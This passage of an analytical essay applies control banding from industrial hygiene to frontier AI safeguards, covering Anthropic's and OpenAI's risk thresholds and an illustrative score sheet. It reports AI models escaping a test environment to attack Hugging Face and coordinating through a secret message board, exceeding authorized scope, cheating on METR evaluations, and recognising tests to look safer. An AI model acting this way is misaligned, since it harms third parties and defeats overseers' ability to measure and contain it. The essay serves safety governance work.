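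In every case, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether the evidence is good enough. Control banding has a similar weakness when the employee who needs the result fills in the form, but the hygienist who checks the form usually has nothing to gain from a milder control.

### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's most recent designation is based on what it expects of models it has not yet released. The threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and automation plausibly accounts for much of the difference.

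Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which together give a ninefold improvement. At double the rate, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, which it then defined somewhat differently, and thought that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It still decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it no longer relied on that judgement alone. It had also committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. This helps when a threshold is unclear, because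 the report is required whether or not the model has crossed it.

In July Anthropic again found that a new model, Claude Opus 5, did not cross the threshold. On 9 November it published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judging that this model had not met the threshold either, but calling the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the documents. The two November statements are compatible because Anthropic based the one in the filing on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on a single model.

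The measured evidence was already close to the threshold. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

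A company that waits for test results will apply its safeguards late, because faster progress appears in the results only after the research behind it has finished. Deciding on a forecast can avoid this delay. But outsiders can check a forecast only if they can see it, and Zinner points out that the filing gives no figure for the expected acceleration, no date and no model names. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from passing on some of the forecasts.

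Anthropic clarified the threshold's definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, when it specified that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It admits that the threshold has been difficult to put into practice.

Meeting it does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for threats, to do ambitious security research, and to assess its models' alignment systematically. It commits to delaying development mainly when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all of them have strong safeguards and its own are weaker.

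### Too late, too discretionary or too cautious

After the break-in at Hugging Face, several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's models appeared to have already reached the Critical level. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls. About two weeks after Fortune published these views, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical, but only for Astra. It has not directly answered the experts, but it has since described the incident and the evidence on Astra as separate developments.

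The experts may have been wrong about the level, because one successful attack does not show that a model can break into many well-protected systems. Their argument about timing is stronger, because a designation made shortly before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model can do during testing. OpenAI has in effect accepted this argument by extending its safeguards to every stage of training.

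Other critics think that the frameworks leave companies too much discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. It adds that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a Critical model. This gap mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI was rewriting the framework while it had a possibly Critical model.

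Companies can also change their rules in response to competition. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework allowed it to release a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, the company had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing an update at all.

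Anthropic defends its looser rules by saying that, in its experience, fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too conservative compared with the level of ability that matters, and fixed lists of safeguards were too rigid. It concedes that companies may then have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments of all leading developers, ideally under national regulation, which would answer the critics better than anything a company can write into its own policy.

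The argument that developers are too cautious starts with the drawbacks of safeguards, some of which developers acknowledge. Classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, and biologists and security researchers are the most likely to notice. Anthropic responds by blocking only a narrow range of material and exempting vetted organizations from some of the blocks. Monitoring burdens every user, including those whose work has nothing to do with weapons.

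Anthropic also argues more broadly that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. This may be true of a long pause in development, but it hardly applies to classifiers or better security, which let a company keep releasing models. Anthropic released Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent under precautionary designations, and evidently neither company lost its place in the market through that level of caution.

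## Applying control banding to an AI system with unknown capabilities

A control banding tool for AI would go further than a precautionary designation. It would score every dangerous ability that nobody has ruled out, then use a table to select safeguards based on the total score and how widely and freely people use the model. No such tool appears to have been published. The score sheet below is only an illustration. It copies the CB Nanotool as closely as possible to find out which parts of the design still work for AI.

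### An illustrative score sheet

The hazard side covers five dangerous capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, breaking into well-defended computers, automating AI research, evading the developer's oversight, and manipulating people on a large scale. Each scores 20 points if tests confirm it, 0 if tests rule it out, and 15 (75% of the maximum) if it is unknown whether the system has it. The exposure side has four factors.

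| Exposure factor | 25 points | 12.5 points | 0 points | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone | Vetted customers | A few named employees | 18.75 |
| Tool access | Live internet, runs its own code | Tools inside an isolated environment | Text only | 18.75 |
| Autonomy | Acts without approval | A person approves important steps | A person carries out every step | 18.75 |
| Duration of a run | Days | Hours | Minutes | 18.75 |

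The two scores go into the CB Nanotool's table of risk levels, with these controls:

- RL1: ordinary terms of use, and the refusals that the model learned in training;
- RL2: classifiers that block harmful requests, and monitoring of accounts;
- RL3: isolation from outside networks, vetted users only, and strong protection of the weights;
- RL4: no use until specialists have reviewed the case.

If nobody knows anything about the model or its use, both scores are 75 and the result is RL3, the same as for an untested nanomaterial. This seems a sensible starting point. The problems begin when test results arrive. For example, tests might confirm that a model can help people make biological weapons and then rule out the other four capabilities one at a time, while the exposure score stays at 75.

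| Results so far | Hazard score | Band | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology confirmed, four unknown | 80 | Very high | RL4 |
| One of the four ruled out | 65 | High | RL3 |
| Two ruled out | 50 | Medium | RL2 |
| Three ruled out | 35 | Medium | RL2 |
| All four ruled out | 20 | Low | RL1 |

The model's ability in biology is the same in every row, but favorable findings about unrelated abilities lower the required control from specialist review to ordinary terms of use. The sheet would require only classifiers and monitoring even if anyone could use this model with live internet access, no approvals and runs lasting days.

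Once tests have settled all five questions, a model needs four confirmed capabilities to score higher than an untested model. The known carcinogen had the same problem in the CB Nanotool, because both tools add up points.

### Letting the worst capability decide

The alternative is to assign each capability its own hazard band and give the model the highest of those bands. In the next table, the hazard is very high for a confirmed capability, high for an unknown one, and low for one that tests have ruled out.

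| Model | Band from added points | Band from the worst capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | High (75) | High |
| Biology confirmed, the rest ruled out | Low (20) | Very high |
| Biology unknown, the rest ruled out | Low (15) | High |
| All five ruled out | Low (0) | Low |

This fixes the ranking. It also resembles existing practice: OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds separately for each domain, so a reassuring result in cybersecurity does not cancel a worrying one in biology. One unanswered question is now enough to keep a model in the high band, so a developer who knows nothing about a model's capabilities cannot lower its band with a single clean test. That drawback seems acceptable when the alternative is to let low scores in other domains offset a weapons capability.

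The rule only covers capabilities on the list, so a model whose only dangerous ability is not listed would still get the lowest band. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* similarly argues that most developers' own frameworks are meant to avoid dangers the developers can already identify, but do much less about threats that nobody concretely understands yet. It adds that none of the frameworks states how much remaining risk is acceptable. The CB Nanotool's list may be incomplete too, but it draws on long experience of how dusts damage the lungs, and nobody has comparable experience of how AI models cause harm.

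The exposure score fails for a different reason. A public chatbot that only produces text, in short conversations, scores 25 and falls in the lowest exposure band. A company's internal test of autonomous agents, with isolated tools and runs lasting days, scores 62.5 although no customer can use them. That order is right for cyberattacks but wrong for biological weapons, because the main worry there is that many people can ask questions and a text-only model can answer them.

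Each capability therefore needs its own exposure factors, much as ISO has separate rules for powders and liquids. The number and vetting of users would matter most for biology, while the model's tools and autonomy would matter most for hacking. The developer would determine the control required for each capability and apply the strictest. If exposure in biology depended only on users, exposure from a public release would always be rated "probable", and any model whose ability in biology was unknown would need a specialist review before release. This requirement is strict but workable, because the leading developers already bring in outside experts before a release.

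Capabilities can also make each other more dangerous. A model that is good at both hacking and evading oversight is more dangerous than either skill alone would make it, so a rule based only on the most dangerous capability underestimates the risk. A tool's designers could add a rule for such pairs if they knew which pairs mattered.

### Published schemes that resemble banding

Several published schemes use parts of the same idea. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) notes that Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US biosafety levels. Drug companies had borrowed from the same levels decades earlier when they developed control banding. The paper criticises Anthropic's early policy for leaving the levels above ASL-4 open-ended, on the grounds that this could give a false sense that developers can keep strengthening safety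 measures for as long as capabilities grow. Control banding makes its limit explicit, since its top level is usually "seek specialist advice" because there is no stronger equipment to recommend.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes sorting training data, instead of models, into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, according to how much each type of data could help an AI system gain dangerous abilities. BDL-1 covers data that would teach a system general patterns in the genomes and proteins of certain viruses. BDL-3 covers data on properties such as transmissibility and virulence in viruses from families likely to infect humans. One advantage is that people can classify data without testing any model. But BDL-0 covers every type of data not named in the other levels, so a dangerous type that nobody thought to name gets the lowest level. The original COSHH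 Essentials table also put substances without hazard statements in its lowest hazard group.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which suggests common thresholds for all developers, comes closest to the way control banding combines hazard and exposure. For misuse, it starts from expected harm and models how harm could occur and the conditions of the model's release. Presumably, the same capability could then be acceptable for vetted customers but not in a public release.

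The European Union's Code of Practice has tiers that resemble bands, as well as a safety margin. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies must set the tiers in advance and assess each systemic risk against them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also favours a margin of safety, and says a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict on a model. Control banding tools don't always meet that standard, since IOM found that different users got widely varying results from the same tool.

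None of these schemes is full control banding, because none assigns points to missing answers or uses a hazard band and an exposure band to select a control. Several conditions determine whether anyone should build a tool that does both, and hygienists can usually assume that those conditions hold in their own work.

### Whether anyone knows how strong the controls are

Drug companies could assign untested compounds to control bands because they knew from years of air measurements what their equipment could do. AI developers have a short list of controls, such as classifiers, vetted access and isolation, but much less evidence of what each achieves. The AI governance research centre GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, compare them across models, or decide how much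 stronger they should become as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says it is unclear whether current safeguards will be effective enough for more capable systems.

HSE could estimate that containment cuts airborne dust about a hundredfold, but nobody can say by what factor a classifier reduces a novice's chance of making a weapon. So nobody knows how far apart the illustrative sheet's RL1, RL2 and RL3 are.

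Applying control banding to AI systems is easier to defend because the evidence for powders is also weaker than it looks. HSE's factors were expert judgements, and nobody had fully validated the concentrations that Dunn and colleagues assumed. Developers can also test a classifier much faster than anyone can study workers' health, because they can pay people to attack it and have results within weeks.

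But these attackers learn, so a classifier that blocked every known jailbreak last month may fail against a new one, and the person who finds it can share it with thousands of others. By contrast, a maintained glovebox that passes a leak test today will contain powder about as well next month. Developers could still come to meet this condition for misuse if they agreed on common tests and repeated them often, but their figures would go out of date much faster than HSE's.

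### The Hugging Face incident and the sealed box

A glovebox can hold any powder because the powder's toxicity doesn't affect the strength of the gloves. A hygienist can therefore recommend containment for a material about which nothing is known. The illustrative sheet likewise recommends isolating an AI model when nothing is known about it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical report, reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to analyse the events of 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), their 91-page analysis focuses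 on how the agents worked together through a secret message board.

The test was meant to measure how well the models could break into computers, and the barrier around it was also made of computers, so the hazard and the control were not independent. Suppose a new model could do ten times as much harm as the old one, and is also so much better at hacking that isolation reduces the risk only tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The remaining risk is then a hundred times greater, but a banding table would suggest ten times, because it assumes that each control works equally well for everything it contains.

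Isolation is still useful, and for some hazards it works just as it does for powders. Knowing a lot about viruses, for example, does not make a model better at getting out of a computer. Limiting who can use a model, or stopping it from using tools, also reduces several kinds of risk, including some that nobody has identified.

OpenAI has evidence that a more capable model need not be harder to contain. After the incident, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. If that result holds in general, a more capable model could be easier to contain because it behaves better.

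But OpenAI tested its own model on a situation it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence about situations nobody has thought of. This protection also relies on the model behaving well, whereas a glovebox does not rely on the behaviour of the powder inside it. The condition mostly holds for knowledge of weapons, but not for hacking or evading oversight. If a model's cyber ability is unknown, the strength of its isolation is unknown too, which undermines the sheet's answer for cases where nothing is known.

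### Training compute as a cheap indicator

The chemists could check the shape of their particles under an electron microscope without knowing whether the powder was toxic. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The developer knows this figure before anyone has tested the model. The European Union uses it to decide which general-purpose models might pose systemic risks, with a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).

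A compute threshold is useful for a first screening because it exempts many small models from further work, but it doesn't help much with the leading ones. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold captured all the frontier models of the time. The threshold has the same weakness as ISO's procedure, which put all six powders in the NIOSH comparison in CB 5. Compute also doesn't indicate what a model is good at, whereas a fibrous shape at least indicates a specific danger.

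Benchmark scores are more specific, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that they cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk on their own. The model can also interfere with its own measurement, a problem that hygienists do not face.

### When the model interferes with the test

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with 50% reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

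| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than 20, and the confidence intervals together span 5 to 11,400 hours, a factor of over 2,000. HSE's dust targets fall tenfold from one hazard band to the next, so a 2,000-fold uncertainty would cover more than three bands.

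METR still reached a conclusion. From other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This is perhaps the best argument for banding AI models, because METR could judge which side of a threshold the model was on without a reliable number for its capabilities, much as hygienists do for an untested powder.

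That conclusion has its own weaknesses. The developer supplied the other scores, and a trend is least helpful for the rare model that departs from it. METR also notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, although METR did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

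Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or behave differently as a result. They cite separate evidence that some models do mention being tested without being asked. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate at which the model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this awareness so often that the evaluator considered its tests unreliable.

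A model that recognizes a test could look safer than it is by deliberately underperforming or by behaving well only during the test. It could also look less safe than it is, if it behaves worse than usual because it treats the consequences as unreal. But a developer who wants to release a model will be much more inclined to investigate a worrying result than a reassuring one, so errors that make the model look safer are more likely to go uncorrected.

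METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result could then mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. On the score sheet, "ruled out" is worth 0 points, but if a model can recognize tests, many of its clean results should probably stay at "unknown".

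The case for using indicators anyway is that they need not be perfect. Developers can combine compute, benchmark scores, the trend and the model's behaviour in everyday use, and it would be hard for a model to distort all of these in the same direction. This combined evidence may be good enough to decide when to apply stronger safeguards, but it is much weaker support for removing them.

### No asbestos at the top of the scale

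Toxicologists can compare a new fibre with asbestos, whose effects on workers are well documented, and a new compact dust with crystalline silica. These materials are reference points for the top of the hazard scale.

AI developers have plenty of known models for the lower end of the scale, because millions of people have used earlier models and developers have a good idea of what those models can do in ordinary use. But no model has caused a catastrophe from which developers could learn how test scores correspond to amounts of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks.

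*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* shows how uneven the evidence is. It can propose a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, although important numbers are still uncertain. There are fewer data for biology, and a key input is missing, experts' estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of making a weapon. The paper separates inputs backed by outside evidence from those that are still assumptions. A score sheet for AI should do the same, because a total such as 75 looks equally precise whether it came from measurements or guesses.

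A developer can still calibrate a new model against its predecessor, which plays roughly the role of a parent material. Anthropic's early decision to apply ASL-3 protections to its next leading model resembles ISO's rule of going up one or more bands from the parent. Knowledge of cyberattacks should also improve fairly quickly, because attacks are frequent and leave records. The Hugging Face incident is a known case towards the upper end of that scale. Equivalent data on biological weapons would have to come from attacks that everyone hopes never happen, so those weights will have to remain expert judgements.

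### Harm to people outside the room

ISO designed its procedure for people who inhale a material at work. If the chemists choose too mild a control, they and perhaps a few colleagues are harmed. An AI model's users are the nearest equivalent to exposed workers, but they may not be the people who get hurt. A user who wants help with a pathogen is a source of the danger, and Hugging Face was not taking part in OpenAI's test. A score for the number of users therefore measures how many chances something has to go wrong, but it is a poor guide to how many people would be harmed if it did.

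Biosafety has dealt with this problem for decades. A virus that escapes a laboratory can infect people who never went near it, and biosafety experts count ease of transmission as a reason for stricter containment. Tiered protection can therefore work even when harm spreads. A control banding tool for AI could likewise treat the scale of the worst plausible outcome as part of the hazard.

The compromise on missing data is harder to apply to AI systems. When Paik and colleagues chose partial points for unknowns, they weighed the burden of extra controls against the health of a small group. With the invented figures used earlier, a glovebox was worth buying if it reduced the chance of serious lung disease by more than 0.4 percentage points. A safeguard that costs a thousand times as much but could prevent a million times as much harm is worth having if it reduces the chance of that harm by more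 than 0.0004 percentage points.

No existing capability test can detect a risk that small, so for the largest harms the tests could almost never justify a milder control. Critics of precaution can reply that the same arithmetic would justify almost any safeguard on almost any model, and that forgoing useful AI also does harm. Both points seem partly right. They suggest a developer should argue openly about the worst case and the downsides of preventing it, because a score of 15 out of 20 measures neither.

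### Abilities that change with the tools

A powder's toxicity changes little from day to day, although coatings can break down and batches can differ. But an AI model's abilities can change a lot when the software around it changes, even if its weights stay the same.

The clearest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two test set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for all companies' models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7%. The other also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and its best score was 99.9%. At the "low" reasoning setting, the gap was larger, with 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other.

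The run that reached 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the roughly $26,000 for the run that reached 62.7%, so more spending does not explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with OpenAI's own set-up.

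A developer who had tested only the standard version could have badly underestimated the model, although solving puzzles is not a dangerous capability and other skills may depend less on the set-up. *Frontier Lag* (2026) concludes more generally that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing configuration unless it comes with a description of how testers drew the ability out.

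This also breaks the separation between the two sides of the score sheet, where tool access counts only as exposure. Moving a powder to a larger room does not change the toxicity that the CB Nanotool scores, but giving a model tools can change what it is able to do. Suppose testers give a model no tools, find that it cannot break into well-defended computers, and enter 0. A customer later connects it to the internet and to software for running code. The exposure score rises by 25 points, but the hazard score stays the same even though the model may now be able to break into those computers.

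A developer who runs the model on its own computers can deal with much of this by banding the model together with a particular set of tools, testing that combination with the best set-up available, and changing the answers back to "unknown" whenever it adds tools or trains the model further. ISO already asks for a review when new information appears, and Anthropic's early definition of ASL-3 included dangerous abilities that a model would show after minimal additional training. The main drawback is the amount of work, because AI products change far more often than a laboratory's stock of powders.

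This solution is not available for a model whose weights anyone can download. Other people can add tools, remove the model's refusals and train it further, and the developer cannot take the weights back. The hazard band would have to cover whatever somebody might later turn the model into, and whoever downloaded it would decide whether to apply most of the controls on the sheet, including classifiers, vetted access and isolation.
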